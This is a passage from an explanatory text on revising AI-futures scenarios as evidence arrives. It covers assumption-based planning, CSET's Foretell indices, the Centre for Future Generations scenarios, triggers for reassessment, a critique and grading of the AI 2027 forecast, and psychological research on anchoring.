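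A signal changes one of the estimates in this calculation. If a government began to draft such a rule, the analyst might raise its probability from 25 to 40 per cent. The average would fall to 39.6, and all four futures would remain possible. The method makes it easy to see what a signal has changed, but the quality of the answer depends on the quality of the judgements, and the method leaves out any event that nobody thought to list.

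### Signposts

RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, because extending past trends had served the Army poorly in plans that looked 30 years ahead. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out five steps:

1. Identify the important assumptions behind a plan. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly were it false.
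2. Find the vulnerable ones, which some plausible event could break within the planning period.
3. Define signposts. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in how vulnerable an assumption is.
4. Define shaping actions, by which the organisation tries to prevent an assumption from failing or to make it fail. ("Shaping" here means acting on the world, not revising a scenario.)
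5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

A university might plan to expand its doctoral programme in machine learning on the assumption that laboratories will still hire graduates in 2031 to run experiments. Agents that run experiments unattended would break this assumption. One signpost might be two large laboratories hiring no junior researchers for a year while their research budgets grow. As a hedge, the university could teach students to check agents' work, a skill that would be useful even if hiring continued.

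The university only has to know which of its assumptions would fail if research were automated, not how likely the whole scenario is. Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, concentrates on assumptions that are both "load-bearing" and vulnerable, which keeps the list of things to watch short.

Dewar and colleagues require signposts to be unambiguous and not the result of an attempt to mislead. Weak signals do not have to meet this standard. GitHub star counts would fail it because people buy stars, and a laboratory's rating of its own automation would be doubtful until an outsider had checked it. A planner can still use such signals to decide where to look for a signpost.

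No controlled test supports the method. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. Army planners found it useful, but that doesn't show that it improved their plans.

### Foretell: from scenarios to measurable questions

In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried to connect scenarios to numbers more directly. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, describe its project, Foretell, using three scenarios for 2025. They differed in whether tensions between the United States and China rose and whether the AI industry boomed:

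- **Tense Economic-Security Balance.** Tensions rise and the industry booms, which brings repeated conflicts between economic and security goals.
- **Virtually Integrated.** Tensions ease and the industry booms, with a remote, global workforce.
- **Domestic & Securitized.** Tensions rise and the industry declines, becoming more dependent on defence money.

After consulting experts, they dropped the fourth combination, falling tensions with a declining industry, as unlikely.

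Nobody can observe "tensions" directly, so they broke each scenario down into predictors, the near-term trends that would lead to it, and found one or more metrics for each predictor. For tensions they used trade, visas for Chinese nationals, American public opinion of China and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. They then showed a crowd of forecasters the past values of each metric and asked them to predict future values. The forecasters were drawn from about 1,000 registered users, mostly graduate students.

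A forecast on its own reveals little, because a metric may simply be continuing on its old course. Page and colleagues therefore also projected each metric forward from its history by a standard statistical method, and compared the two:

trend departure = (forecast or actual value − historical projection) ÷ size of the projection's 95 per cent confidence interval

The division puts steady and erratic metrics on a common scale. In 2019, trade between the United States and China came in $109 billion below the projection, whose confidence interval was $71 billion. The departure was 109 ÷ 71, or 1.5. For 2021 the crowd expected a shortfall of $142 billion, but the interval had widened to $156 billion, so the departure was only 142 ÷ 156, or 0.9. The gap in dollars was larger and the surprise was smaller, because the unusual result for 2019 had by then become part of the history. (These figures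 ignore the minus sign, since falling trade counts towards rising tensions.)

The four metrics for tensions had departures of 0.9 for trade, 1.1 for visas, 0.5 for public opinion and 0 for airspace, with an average of 0.6. Someone who thought trade especially important and airspace unimportant could weight trade at 50 per cent, airspace at 10 per cent and the other two at 20 per cent each, which would give 0.8. The weighting makes little difference because nearly all the metrics departed in the same direction.

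The next table gives the departure for each predictor and the scenarios it supports.

| Predictor | Trend departure | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising US–China tensions | 0.6 | for | against | for |
| Rising Defense Department investment in AI research | 0.2 | for | against | for |
| Rising commercial investment in AI research | 0.2 | against | for | for |
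| Rising migration of skilled workers | −0.3 | for | against | not used |
| Growing remote work in technology | 5.2 | against | for | not used |

Page and colleagues read these results as a close contest between the two scenarios with rising tensions, and expected later questions to help distinguish them. They chose not to calculate a single score for each scenario. With so few metrics and predictors, they argued, further calculation would magnify the errors in choosing and weighting them without adding insight.

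Their own numbers illustrate this. If support counts as positive and opposition as negative, the average for Virtually Integrated is 0.86, against 0.33 for Tense Economic-Security Balance and −0.86 for Domestic & Securitized. The scenario they considered least likely would score highest, only because remote work had soared in the first year of the pandemic. With the median instead of the average, Virtually Integrated would come last at −0.2 and the other two would tie at 0.2. A final score would therefore have depended on the choice of formula, though it would have looked like a finding.

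A trend departure measures how far a metric has left its old path, but it isn't a likelihood ratio, because it doesn't measure how much more probable that departure would be under one scenario than another. The table gives only a direction, which is enough to shape a set of scenarios but not to choose among them.

CSET later checked the forecasts for the first 16 metrics with known outcomes. The crowd's average error, on the same scale as the trend departures, was 0.34, compared with about 0.56 for the historical projections. The crowd did better than the projections on eight metrics, did worse on three, and tied on five. For trade in 2020, the crowd forecast $510 billion, the projection was $635 billion, and the actual figure was $560 billion.

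This evidence is encouraging but thin. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would happen about 23 per cent of the time. Some questions also stayed open to forecasts during the period they asked about, though CSET found that earlier forecasts gave much the same results where it checked. The test covered individual metrics, so it does not show that Foretell could pick the right scenario.

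The crowd expected Defense Department spending on AI contracts and grants to be well above the projection, but it was below. Rising defence investment was one of the predictors supporting the two leading scenarios, so anyone who had already discarded the Virtually Integrated scenario would have relied partly on a mistaken forecast.

### Five AI scenarios built from assumptions

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. In Plateau, larger models stop bringing large gains. In Big AI, agents become very capable but still need human oversight, and a few American companies dominate. In Diplomacy, an alarming incident leads to international cooperation. In Take-off, AI rapidly improves itself. The fifth scenario is Arms Race. Each scenario splits into alternative endings.

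The Centre for Future Generations says it began developing its scenarios by listing 25 factors that could change important decisions. Its team reduced these to nine that were as independent of one another as possible and turned each into a yes-or-no assumption, which gave 512 combinations. One assumption was that agents can make the whole process of AI research and development at least three times faster, whether or not anyone uses them for it. The team discarded the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into about ten storylines, which it later revised and merged.

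Discarding combinations removes branches by judgement, before any signal has arrived. For instance, the team ruled out an escalating race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it thought governments would not otherwise give AI such priority. It also left out futures with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, which it considered plausible but less useful to policymakers. The absence of a future therefore does not mean that evidence has excluded it.

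The Centre considered attaching probabilities to its scenarios but chose instead to help readers understand each possibility. It still revised the scenarios as events unfolded. When Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive models, the team changed an ending of the Take-off scenario to include developers in more countries, and it kept the other scenarios in the set. The revision is a good example of a signal shaping a scenario, but it came too late for structured feedback from the outside experts.

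Some of the scenarios share their opening years, so signals from those years can't distinguish between them. The two endings of the Plateau diverge only in 2027, when the leading company tries a training run five times larger than any public model's. If the run disappoints, investment collapses and AI becomes cheaper and more ordinary. If it succeeds, rivals copy the method, hackers strip the safeguards from a freely available model and cyberattacks multiply. An observer would learn much more about which ending to expect from the result of the run than from earlier product launches.

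The Plateau also contains a predetermined element in Wack's sense. Funding dries up, but very large models still appear in 2026 because companies had already paid for the data centres and begun to build them. New data centres therefore don't rule out even the slowest of the five scenarios.

The Centre added estimates of computing power to make the scenarios easier to compare. The computing power used for the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the Plateau, 3-fold in Big AI, 3.25-fold in Diplomacy and the Arms Race, and 3.5-fold in the Take-off, and growth slows later in all of them. (AI 2027, another scenario from 2025, assumes 3.4-fold growth for the leading company.) The team chose these rates to match the stories, so they describe the scenarios but are not evidence for them. The rates are also so close that measuring a threefold increase in one year would barely help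 tell the scenarios apart.

### Trip wires and triggers

Sarma and colleagues propose five groups of indicators for following AI, each connected to a question on which forecasters disagree.

| Area | What to monitor | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about new problems | Scores on tests that a system cannot pass from memory | Can current methods produce genuine reasoning? |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research and engineering tasks that AI does; its part in new research directions | Will AI speed up its own development? |
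| Economic usefulness | Productivity, and adoption beyond pilot projects | How far does economic change lag behind capability? |
| Investment in computing power | Cost of training runs, and whether larger ones still bring gains | Are there diminishing returns at extreme scale? |
| Sensitive capabilities | Evaluations in areas such as cybersecurity and biology | Can systems act on dangerous knowledge as well as recite it? |

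Sarma and colleagues want such indicators to support a continuing assessment rather than act as trip wires that set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations, reached top scores on tests meant to last for years and spread rapidly among consumers, yet policy did not change dramatically after any one of these milestones. Sarma and colleagues explain that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their importance when a system crosses them and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

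Individual tests can also become obsolete quickly. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still described leading models as well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the set's hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). An automatic response tied to that test would have gone off within months, and might no longer have been the right one.

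Yet the same RAND review recommends explicit triggers for reassessment, tied to observable events. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger commits planners only to reopening a question. A trip wire might require a government to halt all training runs once AI systems automate half of AI research. A trigger at the same threshold would require the government's planners to meet within a month, examine the evidence and either revise their scenarios or record why they had not.

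A good argument for fixing triggers beforehand is that someone who decides what a result means only after seeing it can always explain it away, or find in it what they already believed. The history of ignored milestones may be an example. Each milestone may have mattered less than people had expected, since passing a bar exam is not the same as practising law, or officials may have adjusted their idea of what was impressive. If they had written down a threshold in advance, with the reason for choosing it, they would at least have had to say which. Page and colleagues add that two officials who disagree about where the world is heading may still agree on what to do if a certain scenario is coming, so regular monitoring could alert both.

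A trigger can still be badly chosen. If the threshold is too low, planners will get used to false alarms and stop taking the meetings seriously. If the trigger depends on one company's figures, the company can influence it by changing a definition. It is safer to name the measure, its source and the threshold together, and to let planners use their judgement to reopen the question when no trigger has fired. Slow progress, such as two years without improvement on long tasks, should also trigger a reassessment, because a planner who reassesses only after fast progress will drift towards the faster scenarios.

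### Revising the scenario of automated research

The scenario in which agents do most AI research by 2030 with little human direction needs alternatives before any signal can shape it. In one alternative, agents do most of the coding and run the experiments, while people choose the questions and judge the answers. In another, agents never become reliable over long projects.

Suppose a government proposes that a person must approve every large experiment run by AI agents. The writer could add a branch to the scenario in which agents are capable of doing most research but the law keeps people in charge. A weak signal can justify adding a branch much more easily than removing one, because a future only has to be plausible to deserve a branch.

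Suppose an independent evaluator finds that agents lead 35 per cent (an invented figure) of the research at a large laboratory. The writer multiplies each branch's weight by the probability of that finding in that branch, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 100 per cent.

| Branch | Weight before | Probability of the finding | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents do most research with little direction | 10% | 60% | 22% |
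| Agents do the work, people direct it | 50% | 30% | 56% |
| Agents remain unreliable on long projects | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| The law keeps people in charge | 15% | 30% | 17% |

The finding more than doubles the weight of the running scenario, but the branch in which people direct the work is still the most likely. The branch with unreliable agents keeps a weight of 5 per cent. Three independent findings of the same strength would raise the running scenario to only 55 per cent, and real findings would seldom be independent.

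Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools have raised programmers' commits far more than their releases. A scenario writer could respond by having agents write nearly all the code for experiments sooner, while having them take over judging the results in the same year as before or later. This lengthens the interval between the two steps without changing their order. Shell's planners got the direction of the oil market right but the date wrong, which is a reason to give a range of years for both steps.

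Weak signals can supply details for a scenario. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review became rarer and often perfunctory. A scenario writer could use this to describe a laboratory in 2028 where researchers nominally approve every experiment but read few of the reports. The scene would make the scenario more realistic but not more probable, and it might fit two of the branches equally well.

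Suppose a laboratory opens an enormous data centre on the date it announced two years earlier. All four branches already included the data centre, and its opening on time was about equally likely in each. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, so the writer should leave the branches, weights, dates and details as they were, even though the opening would get a lot of attention and the computing power would matter to what happens next.

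## Checking the AI 2027 scenario against incoming data

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its authors included AI Futures Project director Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and blogger Scott Alexander. The story is a faster version of the running scenario of automated research. It contains many numerical predictions, which its authors have since checked in public.

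### The story and the model behind it

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that focuses on AI systems that can speed up AI research. In 2025, agents are impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice. Coding automation follows in early 2026, and the Chinese government brings together the country's AI projects in mid-2026. A "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. The story then splits into two endings, and humanity survives in only one.

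None of the authors considered 2027 the median date, but they argued that it was plausible and supported this with five research appendices and a computer simulation. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were the main forecasters for the part that estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the forum writer and computational physicist titotal, criticises that part in detail. It summarises a superhuman coder as an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

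The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolates METR's time horizon, here measured at 80 per cent success, until it reaches the length a forecaster thinks a superhuman coder would need.

| Input | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at the start | 15 minutes | METR's measurement |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months, with a range of 2.5 to 9 | Judgement, given METR's 7 months for 2019–2025 and 3.5 months for 2024–2025 |
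| Horizon needed for a superhuman coder | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) or 10 years (Lifland) | Judgement |
| Shape of the curve | About 40 per cent for steady doubling and 40 per cent for accelerating doubling | Judgement |
| Shortening of each doubling, if accelerating | 10 per cent | Judgement |
| Speed-up of research from AI itself | 1.1 at the start, then rising | Judgement |

The authors preferred their second method. It starts from a date at which AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR. It then runs the time-horizon calculation from that date and adds time for five further gaps between benchmark tasks and real work.

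### How shorter doublings change the date

If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the first takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1 and the third about 3.6. The total time for *n* doublings is:

time = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months. The time horizon on this curve therefore becomes infinite 45 months after the start, around the end of 2028.

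The next table shows how long the curve takes to reach each forecaster's threshold. It assumes a working year of 2,000 hours, which puts Jurkovic's threshold about 10 doublings away and Lifland's about 16. It leaves out the speed-up from AI and the extra months the model allows for costs to fall.

| Each doubling takes | Months to a 1.5-month horizon | Months to a 10-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
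|---|---|---|---|
| The same time | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5 per cent less | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10 per cent less | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15 per cent less | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Jurkovic and Lifland disagree about how long a task a superhuman coder must be able to do, and one threshold is 80 times as long as the other. This difference shifts the predicted date by 28 months if the doubling time stays constant, but by only 8 if each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. This question is one of the hardest in the model, but it has little effect on the date if progress accelerates in this way.

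### titotal's objections

titotal's main complaint is that the assumed curve drives the result more than the data do. A Reddit user tested this by starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035, presumably because the starting value still matters in the runs without accelerating doublings. The original model also used exactly 10 per cent in every accelerating run, so the simulation's range of dates did not reflect any uncertainty about that number.

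The authors had given four reasons to expect acceleration, and titotal disputes each of them:

- Companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal replies that correcting for this would make recent progress look slower, since the older models existed for longer before METR's dates for them.
- Going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks may require fewer new skills than going from an hour to a week. titotal doubts this, particularly for language models, because they have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.
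- Horizons doubled faster in 2024–2025 than before. But METR itself had warned that a new kind of training might have given a one-off boost.
- A superhuman AI should have an infinite time horizon. The authors were themselves unsure that this followed from METR's definition.

In another test, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. One was the model's own type of curve with new parameters, and the other was a gentler curve titotal made up. Both fitted the data about equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

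The speed-up from AI has a separate problem. When titotal ran that part of the model backwards, the result implied that AI progress was about 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022. But Jurkovic estimated in the same appendix that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 per cent. The model also applied this speed-up to the supposedly steady curve, so that curve accelerated too.

titotal found that the preferred method made even less use of data than it appeared to. The authors had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, which suggested that AI would match the best human between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation did not use this result. Each forecaster entered a range by hand, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first accused the authors of leaving this input out of their write-up, then found it in a table and apologised.

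The graph the authors showed most often did not come from the model. Its caption gave a 15 per cent reduction per doubling, one data point was twice as high as it should have been, and the two earliest models were missing.

The two-curve test is the hardest of these objections to answer, but it applies to any long projection from 11 data points, including a cautious one. The first doubling time also matters. With steady doubling every 7 months, METR's long-run figure, Jurkovic's threshold would be 70 months away instead of 45. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanks titotal for the substance but thinks the demand for a close match with past data goes too far in several places.

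### The authors' replies and revisions

Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before it appeared and accepted part of it. He agreed to remove the argument about release dates and to explain how the RE-Bench dates had been chosen by hand. A new version of the model in June 2025 treated the 10 per cent figure as uncertain. Lifland also compared the published graph with real simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed that the graph did not represent those runs.

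Lifland still defended his method. He called the model the "least bad" one available and argued that publishing it let other people find its faults, as titotal had just done. That is a good reason to publish the model, but it doesn't make its dates reliable, and Lifland did not fully trust them himself. The model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, while his own was 2030, to allow for mistakes he didn't know about.

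The AI Futures Project later replaced the model with one that predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is a slightly weaker milestone, at which the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The new model still depends heavily on judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He estimated at the time that horizons were doubling every four months, so that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

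In August 2026 the group added two other ways of setting the date, one that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers and one that extrapolates the leading company's revenue. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) come close to conceding titotal's main point. They write that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses" because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, and because people who disagree about acceleration get vastly different dates from the same measurements.

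### Grading the predictions for 2025

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures how fast the world has moved relative to the scenario. It assigns each quantity a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Quantity | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | From 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025 | 74.5 per cent |
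| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI software research from AI | Rising through 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the authors had thought it was at the start |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

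OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 appeared in April 2025. The scenario predicted that the company would reach $500 billion in two months, but it took six, so by dates alone the pace was about a third of that predicted. For SWE-bench, comparing gains is easier. The score rose by 2.5 points, about a fifth of the predicted 13.

The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph. The graph's error had already misled at least one reader. In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's 80 per cent time horizon at 25 minutes. The forum user tdko, in *tdko's shortform*, took this as strong evidence against the accelerating curve, because the graph showed four hours by the end of the year.

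Research speed-up scored badly. The AI Futures Project explains that its starting estimate for 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. AI assistance did improve that year, but from a lower level than the project had assumed. Expressing this result as a pace is awkward because a wrong starting value looks the same as slow progress.

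Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. A simple average over all 15 gives a pace of 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. The graders averaged within each category and then across categories, because they think computing power is a weaker indicator of the speed of AI progress than measures of ability. This gave between 58 and 66 per cent, which they summarise as roughly 65 per cent. Their reason is sensible, but nobody fixed the weighting when the predictions were published, and the choice of weighting changes the result considerably.

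The graders judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, though they admit that one of these, a description of how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true in April 2025. They also recorded misses. For example, the scenario had the leading American companies three to nine months apart, but the actual gap was at most two months.

By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI progress was running at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo used about 75 per cent in his forecast. Some of the rise since the first grading may come from a change in method. The AI Futures Project had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, where progress had been very slow, and the predictions of computing power for late 2025. It also reported a new failed prediction, that China would consolidate its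 AI projects.

### Turning a pace into a date

To convert a pace into a date, count the months from publication to an event in the story and divide by the pace:

new date = April 2025 + (months from April 2025 to the event in the story ÷ pace)

In early 2026 the graders calculated that, at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. These dates follow if the scenario's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and ends in December 2027, 32 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 49 months, or December 2027 and May 2029. If they had started from the superhuman coder in March 2027, the first date would have been March 2028.

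| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% (lowest category figure) | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% (headline figure) | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 75% (average of single predictions) | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 84% (median of single predictions) | May 2027 | June 2028 |

Averaging the same 15 results in different ways shifts the estimated start of the takeoff by up to 11 months and its end by up to 17 months.

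In August, Kokotajlo calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress ran at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60 per cent. Both dates are right if the scenario reaches that milestone around December 2026, a few months before the superhuman coder. This assumption is reasonable because an automated coder is the easier milestone, but the projected dates depend heavily on where the new term is placed in the older scenario. Using March 2027 instead would move the first date to November 2027.

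A bigger assumption is that the pace stays constant. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the world had covered just over five months of the story by December 2025 and was nearly three months behind. The takeoff would begin around the end of March 2027 if the world stayed three months behind, but in December 2027 if it kept moving at 65 per cent. The grades can't distinguish between the two. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's review from the autumn of 2025, expressed its result as a delay of roughly one month, which sounds much less serious than a slower pace.

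The constant pace is also hard to reconcile with the scenario, in which AI makes research faster and faster. The graders partly allowed for this, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future. When they ran their newer model with that assumption, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Ahead of the scenario in November 2026

Three months after the August update, the AI 2027 team concluded that real events had moved ahead of the scenario in one respect. Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reported that scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Human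 researchers still directed the R&D.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly the result if AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9. The AI 2027 scenario reaches that level five months later. All the authors now expected a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that makes human researchers unnecessary, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

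The measurement is imprecise. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration in each case, its contribution is between 1.2-fold and 2.6-fold. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) said that the report "is missing too much".

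Other new data show slower progress than the scenario. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examines the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI. At an 80 per cent success rate, that length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implies, and Naam finds that the gap is widening. A grader who used this series instead of METR's benchmark would have given the scenario's time-horizon forecast a much lower score. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the authors moved in the right direction but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent.

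### What a good match proves

Even if every figure for 2025 had been exactly on schedule, someone who expected AI to remain a tool under human direction could have predicted much the same revenue and computing power. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that people can share expectations about benchmarks and still differ on timelines, because they disagree about how much benchmarks reveal. It gives Lifland and the start-up Mechanize as an example. Some of the five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations share their opening years, so early data can't distinguish between them either.

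Data from 2025 could hardly have contradicted even the model's most controversial assumption, that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. At the starting rate, the horizon would double about twice between April and December 2025. Two doublings take 9 months at a steady rate and 8.6 months if they accelerate. METR's measurements are far too uncertain to detect this difference of about two weeks. The good score for the time horizon in 2025 therefore supports the chosen starting rate but is almost no evidence for or against acceleration, which is what brings the takeoff forward to 2027.

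A poor match would have been more informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pace above one half was 90 per cent likely if a takeoff is coming soon and 70 per cent likely if it is not. Observing that pace would raise the probability of a takeoff soon from 10 per cent to 12.5 per cent, whereas a pace below one half would have lowered it to under 4 per cent. The scenario deserves some credit for matching data that could have counted against it, but rival accounts fit the same data.

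Later events in the story get even less support. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance that AI systems would develop the particular goals they have in the story. A correct revenue forecast has no obvious bearing on those goals, or on how governments respond to them. In early 2026 the graders guessed that even by the end of the year it would be hard to be very confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

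The graders also wrote the scenario. They estimated the research speed-up for both the scenario and the grade, decided which old predictions to remove, and wondered afterwards whether they should have measured public attention to AI differently. They published their grades in a spreadsheet and reported results that embarrassed them, so there is little reason to suspect bad faith. Still, independent graders following rules set in April 2025 would have produced a more convincing number. Even the authors still disagreed about timelines after the grading. In August 2026, with the same grades and the same basic model, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030.

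The best defence of *AI 2027* is that other people can check its predictions. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives about a 6 per cent chance to Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research credits the company for making a prediction, but wishes that it had been more precise and had included intermediate steps. *AI 2027* includes such steps, with dates and often numbers, and most writers about advanced AI have never made so many predictions that could be proven wrong. The *AI 2027* team also published the forecasts of its later model in August, so readers could see in November that even the most aggressive version had given less than a 4 per cent chance to the acceleration that the team now believed was happening.

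## Anchoring on a number or a story

Anchoring happens when a starting number or story influences a judgement more than its strength as evidence justifies. A relevant figure is often a sensible starting point for a forecast, but forecasters make a mistake if they adjust their estimate towards it by more than its likelihood ratio warrants, or keep the estimate close to it when later evidence supports a different one.

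To use invented numbers, suppose an analyst gives the running scenario, in which agents do most AI research by 2030, a 10 per cent chance, and then reads that the head of an AI company puts it at 50 per cent. Company heads tend to be optimistic about their own products, so the analyst thinks such a statement would be only 1.5 times as likely if the scenario were coming as it would be otherwise. The estimate should then rise to about 14 per cent. If the analyst writes down 30 per cent, the extra 16 points look like anchoring, but an onlooker couldn't be sure, because the analyst may privately think the company head is well informed. Psychologists avoid this difficulty by choosing the number at random.

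### Experiments with supplied numbers

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known experiment on anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100, and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that got 10 from the wheel and 45 per cent in the group that got 65. The wheel carried no information about the United Nations, so its likelihood ratio was 1 and the two medians should have been about the same. Instead, a 55-point difference between the starting numbers led to a 20-point difference between the medians. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

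Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, tested anchoring again with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Instead of the wheel, they used four questions from a 1995 study: the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. Each participant first received a number that was much too high or much too low. In every sample and on every question, the group with the high number gave significantly higher estimates. The average difference ranged from about 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. For Everest, which is about 29,000 feet high, typical answers were around 11,800 feet after the low number and 34,500 after the high one.

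These results show that people rely heavily on numbers they are given, but some of that reliance may be reasonable. A participant could take a researcher's figure as a hint, which would make no sense for a number from a spun wheel.

Some psychologists had reported that merely seeing a number unrelated to the question shifts people's estimates. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) rejects this claim, and notes that a meta-analysis and new experiments by David Shanks and colleagues came to the same conclusion. A stray figure in an unrelated headline is therefore unlikely to distort a scenario writer's estimates much. The risk comes from numbers that the writer compares directly with the answer, such as somebody else's predicted date for automated research, last year's benchmark score or the writer's own previous forecast.

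### Imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

A story can act as an anchor even if it contains no numbers. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of the team's record showed no such effect. Asking students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it made no further difference in either experiment.

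*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reviews many similar results. In the first, from 1977, participants read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explained in writing why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical but still judged it more likely after explaining it. In another study, people who had been asked to explain a social theory were more confident in it, even a week later.

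In a 1991 review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed that people explain how something could happen by temporarily assuming it is true and asking how well it fits the evidence. This assumption changes what information they look for and how they interpret the evidence, in ways that favor the hypothesis over the alternatives. On this account, explaining a hypothesis raises people's confidence in it, as does any other task that requires them to treat it as true.

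Writing a scenario is such a task, and it lasts much longer than an experiment with students. A writer who spends months working out how a laboratory would hand its research to AI agents has to assume throughout that it does. By the end, a new benchmark score may look like the next step in the story even if it fits several other stories equally well.

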